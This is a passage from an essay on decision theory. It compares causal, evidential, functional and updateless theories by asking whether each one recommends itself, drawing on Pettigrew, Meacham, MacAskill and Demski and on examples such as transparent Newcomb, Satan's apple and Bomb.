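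Demski too resists MacAskill's division of the question. In *coherent care*, Demski describes an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a shared purpose, like the parts of an animal. Good advice shouldn't set those decisions against one another, as a theory does when it advises someone to become a person who takes Left and then advises that person to take Right. This is a strong objection if the agent's earlier and later selves want the same thing. The selves of Dai's selfish agent may not, because before she opens her eyes she cares about whoever she will turn out to be, and afterwards she cares only about the person facing the bomb.

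### Theories that recommend themselves

We can also compare the candidates by applying each one to the question of which theory an agent should use. Brian Skyrms raised this question in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. Choosing a method for a series of decisions is itself a decision, so a theory can be applied to it and may recommend a rival. A theory is self-recommending, relative to given beliefs and utilities, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those it ranks highest.

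Pettigrew (2023) argues in *On choosing how to choose* that a theory that fails this test, by forbidding its own use, can't be correct. If it were correct, its verdicts about what is permissible would be right, including its verdict that nobody may use it. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use a theory whose verdicts are all right. Passing the test proves little, since a theory that permits everything also permits its own use.

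Pettigrew shows that expected utility theory passes in a setting where the agent's choices have no bearing on the state of the world. Suppose a patient has Illness 1 with probability 0.4 and Illness 2 with probability 0.6. Medicine 1 is worth 9 against Illness 1 and 3 against Illness 2, while Medicine 2 is worth 0 and 10. Their expected values are 5.4 and 6, so the theory picks Medicine 2. A rival theory that picks Medicine 1 does 0.6 worse on average. Expected utility theory picks an option with the highest expected value in every such problem, so no rival can have a higher average over all of them.

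The proof doesn't extend to cases where somebody predicts the agent, because the agent's decision theory then helps determine what is in the boxes. In the transparent Newcomb problem, EDT ranks always taking only box B far above what EDT's followers do, so it recommends replacing itself. CDT also recommends replacing itself in Satan's apple, where it ranks stopping after 100 pieces above taking them all. Meacham notes that both theories would recommend themselves to agents who could bind themselves, but he doesn't accept this as an excuse because he has rejected the Binding Principle.

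Pettigrew's argument is too strong if it applies to every possible world. If a demon tortured anyone who used the correct theory of rational choice, whichever that is, the theory would surely recommend that people stop using it, but this wouldn't make its other verdicts wrong. MacAskill similarly says that if the world burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his child adopted another theory. The test is more reasonable if limited to problems where other agents respond to what someone would do, not to the theory behind it. The transparent boxes and the apple are both of this kind, so they still pose a problem for CDT and EDT.

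Global CDT is not meant to pass this test. MacAskill expects the best method of choosing to be a messy set of rules of thumb, different from CDT, EDT and FDT, and he sees nothing wrong with a standard that recommends a different method. Son of X does better on the test than X. According to the beliefs X held when it rewrote itself, no available way of deciding was better than Son of X's, so Son of X has no reason to change as long as it judges by those beliefs.

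Meacham says that his cohesive rules pass, because they rank strategies by the standard their followers then act on. But he cautions that his definition of self-recommendation assumes a theory's advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs, utilities and options, and only the second formula meets that condition.

Even updateless theories may need further assumptions to recommend choosing a successor that follows the same theory. A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that an updateless evidential agent wouldn't choose a successor of its own kind. The successor decides later, so its decision may be correlated with facts that the original agent's decision isn't. By the original agent's standard, the successor would then give weight to things that the original agent can't influence. Demski replied that such results always depend on assumptions, and that the useful question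 is when an agent would choose a successor like itself.

The test also can't settle what to do in Bomb. When the agent sees the bomb, cohesive decision theory still recommends itself, because it still ranks strategies by her initial beliefs. But CDT now recommends itself too. The predictor is dead and nobody will predict her again, so she can no longer gain anything by being someone who takes Left.
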